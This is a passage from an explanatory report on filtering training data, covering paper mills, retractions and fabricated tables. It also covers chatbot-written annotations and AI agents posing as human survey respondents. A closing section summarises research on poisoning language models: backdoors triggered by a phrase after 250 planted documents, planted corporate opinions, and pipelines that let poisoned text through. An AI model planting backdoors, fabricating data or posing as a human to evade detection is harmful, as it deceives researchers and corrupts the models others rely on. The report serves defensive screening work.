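3. It flags the sequence if the match contradicts the description.
4. A person verifies the flag.

Park and colleagues used a sequence-checking program to screen more than 11,700 papers. The program flagged 3,423, and manual checks confirmed wrong sequences in 712, or 21% of those flagged. In one set of 174 studies that each silenced a single gene in cancer cells, 75 had wrong sequences. Of those 75, 31 used the same strand, or a close variant of it, as a control, even though it matches a gene called *TPD52L2*. Independent laboratories would be unlikely to make the same mistake so often, so the repetition is better evidence of a shared source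 than any single error.

A single wrong nucleotide sequence in a paper may be an honest mistake. *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications* found that 3.8% of 6,647 sequences in *Molecular Cancer*, a high-impact journal, were wrong. A developer can act on such an error without deciding whether it was deliberate. The pipeline should check sequences before it discards tables, where authors often list them.

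A simpler check is to have a program compare the cell lines named in a paper with a list of lines known to be misidentified. Laboratories have found that some widely used lines are not what their labels claim. Scancar and colleagues note that a quarter of the misidentified lines are supposed to be gastric cancer and 15% liver cancer. Honest researchers have used these lines too, so a match is stronger evidence that a result is unreliable than that the paper came from a mill.

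### Editors, authors and journals

Mills also leave traces in publication records. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong et al., 2025) studied *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor who handled each paper. The study tested whether each editor had accepted more papers that were later retracted than chance would explain, allowing for changes in the retraction rate over time. The journal had retracted 702 of its 276,956 papers, or about 0.25%. At that rate, an editor who accepted 100 papers would have about a one in 140,000 chance of seeing five or more retracted.

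Richardson and colleagues flagged 45 of the journal's editors based on retractions, critical comments on PubPeer and the papers the editors submitted to one another. These editors were 0.25% of the total and handled 1.3% of the papers, but they accounted for 30.2% of the retractions. Those figures mean the journal had retracted about 6% of the papers they accepted and 0.2% of the rest. Some of that gap may be because the journal investigated certain editors' papers as a group. The flagged editors' unretracted papers still deserve a closer look, but an editor's record is not enough to reject them.

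Papers that share images were published in batches. Richardson and colleagues linked 2,213 papers through reports of duplicated images, and nearly every cluster of linked papers was concentrated in a few years and a few publishers. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the 2,213 papers.

A blocklist of bad journals soon goes out of date. One business, ARDA, advertises guaranteed publication in journals listed on its website. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. When the database Scopus dropped a group of journals in 2020 and 2021, ARDA removed them and added others. Scopus later dropped a third of the listed journals it had covered in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all its active journals. A screener could also look for papers outside a journal's subject. Richardson and colleagues found an article about roasting hazelnuts in a journal about HIV/AIDS care, and between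 34% and 98.7% of the papers in five of ARDA's listed journals were out of scope.

Most journals don't name the handling editor, and the researchers could identify only 8.8% of *PLOS ONE* authors with certainty. Network signals will therefore be missing for most papers in a large collection.

### Formulaic studies of public health data

Some suspicious papers use real data. A public health survey may record hundreds of measurements on thousands of people, and anyone can test whether any two are associated. If an author tests 20 blood measurements against 50 diseases, about 50 of the 1,000 pairs will look significant at the usual 5% threshold even if no real association exists. Each of these pairs can become a paper with the same structure and correct arithmetic.

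Nature's *Low-quality papers based on public health data are flooding the scientific literature* (2025) reports that authors used five large open databases to produce thousands of formulaic papers. GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) describes a larger analysis of 36 health datasets by Spick and colleagues. The researchers used publication trends from before 2023 to forecast the number of papers based on each dataset, then compared the forecasts with the actual numbers. Nine datasets stood out, including the US health survey NHANES and UK Biobank. Together they accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, about twice as many as forecast.

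The forecast can't identify the extra papers. A surge can also occur without a mill, for instance when many independent authors follow the same tutorial or share code. A developer could cap the number of recent papers from each of these datasets, or favor those that test a preregistered prediction.

### A classifier for cancer papers

Scancar and colleagues tested whether titles and abstracts alone could reveal a mill's templates. They combined 2,202 cancer papers tagged as paper-mill products in the Retraction Watch database of retractions with 2,202 presumed genuine papers as controls. They trained BERT, a small language model that can classify text, on 70% of these papers and used the rest for tuning and a first test.

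BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so the researchers split each title and abstract into sentences and gave every sentence its paper's label. To score a new paper, the model estimates the probability of paper-mill origin for each sentence and averages the results. If six sentences score 0.9 and four score 0.2, the paper scores 0.62. The researchers set the threshold to favour specificity.

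In the internal test, the model correctly classified 239 of 276 paper-mill papers (87% sensitivity) and 263 of 275 controls (96% specificity). In an external test on 3,094 suspected mill papers listed by image-integrity experts and 3,100 new controls, sensitivity was again 87% and specificity was 99%. The model also flagged 72% of 873 papers in which other researchers had found problems with sequences or cell lines, though it had no information about those problems.

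The model flagged 261,245 of 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, or 9.87%. The share flagged rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. In 2022, it exceeded 10% even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor.

How many of these flags are right depends on prevalence. An earlier estimate put mill papers at 3% of biology and medicine, but the share may be higher in cancer research:

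| Assumed prevalence | Flags that are right, internal error rates | Flags that are right, external error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40% | 73% |
| 10% | 71% | 91% |

Correcting the flagged share for detector errors gives a prevalence of 7.1% with the internal error rates, which would mean the model wrongly flagged about 98,000 papers. With the external rates, the prevalence is 10.3% and the model would have wrongly flagged about 24,000.

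Flag rates for two groups of papers support the lower estimate of the false-positive rate. The model flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s, and most of those flags are probably false alarms because researchers first reported mill activity in the 2010s. It also flagged only 2% of papers from the United States, so its false-positive rate there can't be much above 2%. But these groups may not resemble the papers most likely to be wrongly flagged.

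### Controls and Chinese authors

The model flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions. Most of the paper-mill papers used for training came from China, so the model may have learned to recognise Chinese scientific English, or the topics Chinese hospitals study, rather than paper-mill templates.

Scancar and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing their controls carefully. They included 101 papers from Chinese institutions in four leading journals, such as *Cell*, and 600 highly cited papers from Taiwan, where most people speak Mandarin. The other controls were papers from Sweden, Finland and Norway, and papers from other countries in the same four journals. These choices kept undetected mill papers out of the controls, but they also excluded ordinary studies from Chinese hospitals in middling journals. A model could therefore do well in both tests by separating modest research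 from excellent research.

In response to the concern that the model over-flags Chinese authors, Scancar and colleagues point out that it wrongly flagged only 39 of 3,375 controls. They add that Chinese papers made up 90% of the mill papers it missed but only 47% of all test papers, which they wouldn't expect from a model with that bias.

Neither argument settles the matter. The controls included few ordinary Chinese papers, so the tests had little chance of producing false alarms on such papers. Comparing 90% with 47% is also misleading, because only mill papers can count as misses. The two tests covered 6,745 papers, of which about 3,170 were Chinese and 3,370 were mill papers. If nearly all the Chinese papers were mill papers, as the choice of controls suggests, then about 90% of the mill papers were Chinese, and the model missed Chinese mill papers at about the same rate as other mill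 papers.

If the model's false-positive rate on genuine Chinese papers is 1%, mills produced about 40% of Chinese cancer papers, and nearly every flagged paper came from one. If the rate is 20%, mills produced about 24%, and the model has wrongly flagged some 76,000 papers. To measure the rate, someone would have to run the model on ordinary Chinese papers whose results other laboratories have reproduced, or whose original records an expert has checked. Scancar and colleagues suggest manually verifying a larger and more varied set of Chinese papers. Until that is done, a developer who deletes every flagged paper risks removing a lot of sound research on diseases that are common in China, such as gastric and liver cancer.

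### What publishers run

Publishers screen manuscripts before review and coordinate through the STM Integrity Hub, which their trade association runs. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, describe two of Springer Nature's own tools. Geppetto looks for AI-generated nonsense text, and SnappShot looks for duplicated gel and blot images. According to Zimmer and Bousquet, publishers also check authors' past retractions, affiliations and the authenticity of their email addresses. A publisher can also spot a manuscript under review at two of its journals, which nobody can tell from the published paper.

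Publishers keep the details of their screening methods secret because mills adapt to any method they know about. As a result, an editor may learn only that a manuscript has a "high risk" of coming from a mill, and have little information for judging the warning. Three journals now use Scancar and colleagues' model in this way. They don't tell authors when it flags a manuscript, and staff make the final decision.

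Keeping the detection method secret matters less when screening published papers, because a mill that reads the BMJ article can change its next template but not the abstracts it has already sold.

### Retracted papers in training sets

The simplest filter checks papers against a list of retractions. The Retraction Watch database held 64,457 records in June 2025, and anyone can download it through Crossref, the organisation that registers identifiers for papers.

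At least one public training set has not been filtered for retracted papers. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched peS2o, the scientific part of the Dolma training set, for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022 and found about 12,200. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Gracia matched papers by title and year, and 145 of 150 matches were correct. An AI model did the checking, so the figures are less certain than if people had done it.

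A retraction doesn't always mean fraud. Among the matches, 22% of the notices cited a paper mill or manipulated peer review, 27% cited errors or unreliable results, and 7% cited falsified or fabricated data. Another 10% cited duplicate publication, where the findings may be sound. *THEMIS* (2026) started from 1,432 retracted papers and kept only the 41 that strictly matched its categories of fraud. Retraction lists are therefore reasonable for removing papers but poor for training a fraud detector, unless someone sorts them by reason first.

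The list also misses most mill papers. Only 2,270 papers in the cancer collection had a retraction tagged as paper-mill work, about 1% of the number of mill papers the classifier appears to have found. Retractions come an average of about 34 months after publication, according to Mo and colleagues, so a developer should download the list again before each training run.

Language models usually fail to identify retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted papers. The models described 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted, although journals had retracted them all at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Tools that can search the web also make mistakes. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*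 (2026) tested nine free tools. The best, ChatGPT 5, handled 8 of 15 retracted papers correctly in all five tasks. Three tools marketed for research scored zero on this measure, and they often included retracted work in topic overviews without a warning.

These tests don't prove that the models learned false findings from retracted papers in their training data, because a tool may have found the paper online. Gracia tested for a direct effect in law, comparing a model trained on uncorrected European laws with its base model, and found that the trained model was no more likely to prefer the erroneous wording. Nobody has yet shown how much removing retracted papers from training data changes a model's answers.

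Paper-mill papers might be labelled instead of removed. When Gracia showed models the original and corrected versions of a legal passage, the models chose the corrected one 53% of the time. When each version carried its date and status, four of the five models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. But those labels were in the question, and labels in the training data might work less well.

### Screening a collection of papers

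A developer can start by checking every paper against the retraction list, matching by identifier if the paper has one and by title and year otherwise. Searching titles for "RETRACTED" misses any copy the crawler saved before the retraction. The developer can remove, without further review, papers retracted for unreliable data, manipulated images or mill involvement. The retraction notices are worth keeping, because a model can learn from them which findings failed.

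The next step is to score the remaining papers for tortured phrases, wrong reagents, suspicious editors or journals, and template-like abstracts. Asking a chatbot to find bad papers is a poor substitute for this scoring. When Thelwall asked the same three models whether published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, one, Gemma 3, flagged at least 97% of the articles in every journal tested.

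Two independent signals are much stronger evidence than one. If 10% of papers come from mills, the odds that a given paper did are 1 to 9. The cancer classifier flags 87% of mill papers and 4% of controls in the internal test, so a flag multiplies the odds by 87/4, or about 22, which gives a probability of 71%. If wrong sequences occurred in 40% of mill papers and 4% of genuine ones, finding one would multiply the odds by another 10 and raise the probability to 96%. Both signals are more common in certain kinds of gene research, so they are not fully independent and the true figure would be somewhat lower.

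The developer can hold back papers with two or more strong signals until someone reviews them, and down-weight those with only one by showing them to the model less often. Down-weighting limits the influence of mill papers while keeping some material from fields where false alarms may be common, but it doesn't separate genuine papers from mill papers. If 71 of 100 flagged papers came from a mill and the developer samples 30% of the 100, about 21 mill papers and 9 genuine ones remain.

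When a bad paper is removed, the work that relied on it remains. Mo and colleagues cite a study that found 1,330 retracted clinical trials in 4,095 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials. In 16% of these analyses, removing the retracted trials changed whether the pooled result was statistically significant. Few of the reviews containing these analyses had been corrected, so a developer building a medical collection should check for retractions among the trials behind each review as well as of the review itself.

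## Checking data tables, annotations and survey answers

A screener can test whether measurements or ratings are possible and whether they vary as real ones do, even though they have no wording or pixels to inspect. For paid annotations and survey answers, how a person typed an answer can be better evidence than the answer itself.

### Impossible averages and p-values

The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether a reported average of whole numbers is possible. Suppose 28 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and a paper reports a mean of 5.19. The answers must add up to a whole number. Rounded to two decimals, a total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18, and 146 gives 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so the paper contains an error.

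The mean of 28 whole-number answers can take only 28 of the 100 two-decimal values between one whole number and the next, so an invented mean with random decimals would fail the GRIM test 72% of the time. With 80 answers, it would fail only 20% of the time. *Statistical heartburn*, which applied GRIM to four papers from the Cornell Food and Brand Lab, limits the test to samples below 100 for means reported to two decimals.

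The test can wrongly flag a correct mean when the screener has the wrong number of answers. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, a total of 140 from 27 answers gives 5.19. If each person's score is an average over three questions, there are 84 answers, and a total of 436 also gives 5.19.

Failing GRIM is weak evidence of fabrication. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) reports that about half of the psychology articles GRIM's creators examined had at least one inconsistent mean. Many errors in one set of papers are stronger evidence, and GRIM and related checks found at least 150 in the four Cornell papers. Another program, SPRITE, builds sets of answers that match a reported mean and standard deviation. Its results for one of the Cornell lab's studies suggested that some children aged three to five had eaten 46 or more carrots.

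The program statcheck recalculates the p-value of each test it finds in a paper's text to check for inconsistencies. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. If a paper reports t(28) = 2.20 and p = 0.01, statcheck gets 0.036 and flags the mismatch. By default it assumes a two-tailed test, which counts extreme results in both directions, so it could flag a correct one-tailed p-value of 0.018. It can also flag p-values that authors have properly adjusted for multiple comparisons.

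*The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* cites validation studies in which statcheck had a sensitivity above 83% and a specificity above 96%. At a 4% false-positive rate, 56% of papers with 20 correct results would get at least one false flag, assuming errors are independent.

Mo and colleagues point out that neither test detects data from a fabricator who invents plausible rows and calculates the statistics correctly. Anyone who has a chatbot generate the rows and run the analysis gets consistent statistics without extra effort.

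### Last digits and groups that are too similar

With the rows themselves, a screener can test the last digits. In precise measurements that vary widely, each digit from 0 to 9 should come last about equally often, whereas people inventing numbers tend to favour some digits. The usual test compares the observed counts with the expected ones:

chi-square = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Among 300 values with random last digits, each digit should appear last about 30 times. If 7 and 8 each appear last 50 times and every other digit 25 times, the chi-square statistic is 33.3. Random digits would produce a statistic that high in about one in 8,000 datasets.

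The test can wrongly flag genuine data when people or instruments round. The Barthel Index, a score of how well patients manage daily tasks, goes up in steps of five, so every genuine value ends in 0 or 5. Benford's law, which predicts that about 30% of values start with 1, has stricter requirements. Crone and Green write that it needs at least 250 observations, ideally ranging from 1 to 100,000, and doesn't apply to normally distributed data. These requirements exclude most clinical and psychological measurements.

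Another test looks for groups that are too similar. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, so the groups should differ slightly in age, weight and so on before treatment starts. Suppose each of two groups has 50 patients, and ages have a standard deviation of 10 years. The average ages would be within 0.1 years of each other in only about 4% of trials. Close averages give p-values near 1, and one way to combine several of them is:

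chi-square = −2 Σ ln(1 − p)

Crone and Green give an example with p-values of 0.918, 0.920 and 0.911. Combining them gives a statistic of 14.89, a value that three independent comparisons of genuine data would reach about 2% of the time. At that threshold, a screener would wrongly flag about 200 of 10,000 genuine trials, so a large collection needs a stricter threshold. Mo and colleagues describe Carlisle's analysis of 5,087 trials, in which a stringent threshold flagged about 1.6% of the unretracted trials. The analysis also drew attention to three authors with multiple retracted trials.

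The calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, but groups with similar heights usually have similar weights. It also assumes simple randomisation, but many trials deliberately balance their groups by age or sex. Rounding also causes false alarms. If the paper in the example reports ages in whole years, the two averages will be identical in about 20% of honest trials.

### The dataset that GPT-4 fabricated

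In 2023, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare had GPT-4 fabricate a clinical dataset, using a feature that let it write and run Python code. According to Awesome Capital (2023), a blog that reposted a MedPage Today article, they asked for data on 300 eyes of 250 patients with keratoconus, a disease that distorts the cornea. Each patient had supposedly received one of two kinds of corneal transplant. The researchers included a large set of rules in their prompts and aimed for skewed results.

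The journal *Nature* asked the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu to examine the data. They found the flaws only after a thorough check, the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reports. Many names did not match the patient's sex, and ages clustered in an unlikely way.

Wjst got the dataset from the Italian researchers and described a separate analysis in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* The analysis used a "quick & dirty" script and found seven flaws. No values were missing, which almost never happens in a real clinic. Surgeons had apparently done planned operations at weekends, an unusual number of patients were 17, and one measure of vision took only five different values. The records for patients with two treated eyes made no sense, and the second and third digits of two variables were unevenly distributed. The seventh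 flaw was the mismatched names.

Most of these flaws are easy to avoid once someone has pointed them out. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), now including Wjst, tested how far they can be avoided by having GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies. Signs of fabrication turned up in 103 of 304 tests (33.9%). Mismatched names, weekend visits and very weak correlations between variables accounted for 12 signs each, and repetitive last digits for 7.

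They then wrote detailed instructions to avoid these problems and generated 12 more datasets. Only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) flagged a problem, and four datasets passed as authentic. If each test wrongly flagged 5% of genuine datasets, they would fail about 15 of 304 tests. As a group, the improved fakes may therefore look no more suspicious than real data on these tests.

### Newer models and the relationships between columns

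Models from 2026 can match averages almost perfectly, but they still have trouble reproducing relationships between variables that they haven't been given. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) calculated summary statistics for 12 variables from 1,000 real records of patients with hip fractures. They gave these statistics to three models and asked each for 1,000 plausible patients. They did not supply any correlations, which measure how closely two variables move together on a scale from −1 to 1.

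| | Real data | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the means, in standard deviations | – | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Correlation of total rehabilitation with length of stay | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of days to surgery with days to rehabilitation | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

Claude's data also contained logical errors, with 24 patients receiving more rehabilitation than their time in hospital allowed, even on a generous limit. None of the synthetic datasets had missing values, whereas 49% of the otherwise eligible hospital records were missing at least one. This comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers had removed incomplete records before calculating the statistics.

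The distorted relationships also affect models trained on the data. A statistical model trained on real patients explained 26% of the variation in how well patients managed daily tasks at discharge. When tested on real patients, models trained on the GPT and Gemini data explained 17% and 15%, and the one trained on Claude's data did worse than guessing the average. Yet within Claude's data, the same kind of model explained 63%, so the invented patients were far more predictable than real ones.

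A screener can compare a suspect table's correlations with those in genuine studies of the same subject. Crone and Green describe an experiment in which people invented data for a standard psychology task, and the correlations in the invented data varied far more than those in real studies. But the method needs several genuine datasets, which may not exist for a new topic. Momosaki and colleagues generated only one dataset per model and weren't trying to deceive anyone, whereas a fabricator could give the model the real correlations.

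Investigators are starting to use AI too, but there is little evidence yet of how well it finds fabricated tables. Mo and colleagues describe CluePoints SMART, which uses machine learning to find hospitals whose data look different from those of other hospitals in the same trial. It monitors trials in progress and can't help with a published study from a single hospital. *How AI will end science fraud* (Schneider, 2026) says that AI can learn to find tiny duplications in chemical spectra but can also generate convincing raw data. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) studied the related task of checking whether published results can be reproduced, and found that AI had no advantage over human-only teams.

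For now, getting the original rows is probably more useful than applying a more sophisticated test to the summary. Mo and colleagues report that editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined patient-level data from 153 submitted trials and judged that 44% contained false data.

### Paid annotations

Developers use people's labels, rankings and written answers in later training stages, often to teach a model what people prefer. If an annotator has a chatbot produce them, the developer gets a model's judgement instead of the human judgement it paid for.

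Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early estimate of how often this happens. In June 2023 they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $1 to summarise a medical abstract. Using a text detector trained for this task, they estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries. Keystroke records supported the estimate, since the detector classified as human-written all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. The sample was small, and chatbots save a lot of effort on summarising.

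A larger study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), tested ways to prevent model use by dividing 720 workers on the platform Prolific into nine groups. Without restrictions, estimated model use was 27.6%. Asking workers directly not to use a model reduced it to 24.0%, and also showing the abstract as an image, which prevents copying, reduced it to 15.9%. Asking workers afterwards was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 whose timing or pasted text indicated model use admitted it.

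These measures have drawbacks. Blocking paste removes one of the best signs of model use. People told not to use a model left more of the essential keywords out of their own summaries. Images are also a weaker barrier now that chatbots can read them. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) puts reported model use in text-heavy tasks at nearly a third.

Agreement between annotators, a standard measure of quality, can hide chatbot use. In the Prolific study, machine-written summaries resembled one another more than human ones did. Suppose two people using the same chatbot agree on 95% of labels, and any other pair agrees on 70%. If 30% of annotators use the chatbot, both members of a random pair use it 9% of the time, and overall agreement rises to about 72%, which would look to the developer like slightly better work. Comparing each annotator's labels with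 a chatbot's labels for the same items would be more informative, especially on items the chatbot gets wrong.

### AI agents that answer surveys

AI agents can also complete whole surveys. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes one built with OpenAI's o4-mini and a prompt of about 500 words. The program gives the agent an age, income, education and home state, stores its earlier answers, and types one key at a time with plausible typos. The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts at attention checks, which catch careless people with instructions such as "pick this answer". It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for models but hard for people, such as reciting the US Constitution.

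Repeating a question later in the survey probably wouldn't expose this agent, because it remembers its earlier answers, but excessive consistency might. Its answers to a set of questions about enjoying difficult thinking had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.99, where 1 means that answers to related questions agree perfectly. But alpha was only 0.49 on another scale, so no simple cut-off would catch it. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* notes that model-generated answers can also vary less than human ones, which a screener can see only by comparing whole samples.

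Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey is much easier than going undetected on a platform that tracks identities, devices and behaviour over time. Two of them have worked for or advised Prolific, which sells access to participants tracked this way, but the distinction is fair.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured both the tests and the platforms. They gave a survey with 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to several AI agents, and to participants on seven platforms. Five tests rarely flagged the people but often flagged the agents. The best looked for typing that was too fast or too even, too few keystrokes, or unnatural pasting. Others used hidden instructions that only software would read. These are some of the shares flagged:

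| Who or what answered | Typing test alone | Any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Qualtrics | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 37.0% | 41.0% |
| Commercial agents with simple instructions | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT Atlas with a person's help | 63.3% | 66.7% |

If the tests catch every agent, applying the prevalence correction used for web pages gives an estimate that agents wrote about 3.7% of the answers from Prolific and 39.5% of those from Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure could be close to zero, because the 2.4% false-positive rate comes from only five people, and people at home may paste text or look up answers in ways that people watched by a researcher would not.

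Mechanical Turk participants rated using AI in surveys as much more ethical than people tested in person did, with averages of 2.33 and 0.86. Removing the flagged answers lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, and the remaining difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

One agent passed every test its designer tried to evade, but the designer knew the tests in advance and could practise on them. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so using it to earn survey payments would lose money. Someone trying to bias a model's training might accept that loss. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend changing the tests regularly.

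A study by Prolific found less contamination. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's checker flagged under 1% of about 4,800 answers from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. In a trial, it flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people, though its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. Westwood objects that outside researchers can't test the checker. Most of the flagged answers were worse than a chatbot's, so they may have come from older, simpler bots.

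Some survey respondents who appear to be bots are people. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that Litman found people abroad with little English answering surveys for money, and a trade in Mechanical Turk worker accounts. Identity checks address this kind of fraud and make it harder to run many agents at once. Zhang and colleagues note that platforms with low failure rates, such as Prolific, have enrolment procedures that seem to prevent such fraud. But an identity check can't stop a verified person from consulting a chatbot. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question.

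Typing records exist only if the platform collects them while people work, so a developer buying finished annotations has to arrange for them in advance. Choosing the better of two answers takes a single click and leaves almost no typing to examine. Asking annotators to write a short reason for some of their choices would produce typing to check, but it would take more time per item.

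## Finding text planted to mislead a model

Someone who plants text wants to change the model, whereas paper mills and people who cheat on surveys want money, and any effect they have on a model is a side effect. The attacker can also study public filters before publishing anything. Screeners may also need to remove a larger share of planted text than of ordinary machine-written pages. Removing 90% of the ordinary pages removes most of the harm they could do, but if an attack needs only a few hundred documents, the remaining 10% of the planted text may be enough for it to work.

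### How many documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each training set. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

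The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 planted documents but failed with 100. The researchers measured its effect by the rise in perplexity after the trigger. Text had visibly broken down at a rise of 50, and the successful backdoors caused rises of more than 200 by the end of training.

Larger training sets did not weaken the effect. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet they worked about equally well in both. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where 100 times as much clean data made little difference.

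An error limit set as a percentage is of little use against planted text, because even 0.1% of Olmo's web documents would be 9.7 million documents.

Producing gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger. Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents could teach a more complex behaviour, or whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that planted behaviour can survive clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

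Planted opinions seem to fade more than backdoors do. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens came from text favouring one company over a competitor. This made a model with 1.3 billion parameters prefer that company 19 percentage points more often, but only 2.6 points of the increase remained after fine-tuning on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points. One possible reason opinions fade more is that clean examples can correct an opinion directly but almost never contain a backdoor's trigger.

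### What tarpits and a poisoning service left behind

Zhang and colleagues studied the output of tools that people already use against AI crawlers. Three researchers manually checked 322 documents from the poisoning service Poison Fountain. They found defects in 66.5% of the 164 code documents and 69.6% of the 158 text documents. More than half of the code documents misused a real programming interface, and more than half had broken logic. About 42% of the text documents stated an invented fact.

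The researchers then ran a larger sample through the public pipeline behind StarCoder2, a model for writing code. The pipeline kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Among the hand-checked documents, it reduced the share that were defective only from 66.5% to 65.2%.

Results for text varied widely between pipelines. These are the shares that three public ones kept:

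| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

DCLM is less effective than it looks, because it removed real documentation as thoroughly as planted text. A single formatting rule caught most of the planted text that the pipelines removed, but it removed real documentation at an even higher rate. The unfiltered pages did badly partly because only 28% of them were in English. None of these filters checks whether a statement is true or whether a program does what it should, so their pass rates don't measure correctness.

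Some text planted to mislead models has reached public archives. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents of this kind in Common Crawl's six crawls from January to June 2026. Crawler tarpits produced 550 of them and Poison Fountain produced 14, all on sites run by the tools' developers. Only one tarpit page reached FineWeb, and it came from an earlier crawl. The researchers expected about one, because FineWeb's filters keep about 3% of that tarpit's pages.

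These numbers are small, and the researchers did not train a model on the output, so its effect is unknown. Scattered errors may also affect a model less than 250 documents that all contain the same response would. The code result depends on someone uploading the code to public repositories, where code pipelines collect their data.

### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

A screener could instead check what a page claims. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a public training set, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to repeat medical errors but did as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers.

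Alber and colleagues' defence compares a model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as "insulin treats diabetes". An answer claiming that insulin treats measles would match nothing in the graph. The method caught 91.9% of harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value (PPV):

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

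Solving for positive predictive value (PPV) gives about 80%, so about one flag in five was wrong. These figures don't determine the false-positive rate, which also depends on how much of the test material was harmful. The rate would be about 23% if half of the material was harmful, and about 2.5% if a tenth was.

Even at the lower rate, checking a training set of a million medical pages, ten of them planted, would find about nine of the ten and wrongly flag 25,000 others. Checking training pages also differs from the test Alber and colleagues ran. A long page makes many claims, any of which could set off a false alarm, and the check could flag new discoveries because they are missing from the graph, just as false claims are.

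The check would take a lot of computing, because a language model would have to read each page and write out its claims. Detection on Olmo's web documents would take 1,000 workers four days. Listing the claims in those documents with a model the size of Open Pangram would take longer, since writing a list takes more steps than producing one score. Checking only medical pages would require much less computing, but other subjects may have no suitable graph. A list of baseball teams would expose the "Fort Worth Astros", but someone would have to build and update such a list for every topic.

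Asking a language model to judge the page doesn't require a graph, but it is less reliable than asking people. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the criteria their human annotators had used. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.92.

### Judging the source

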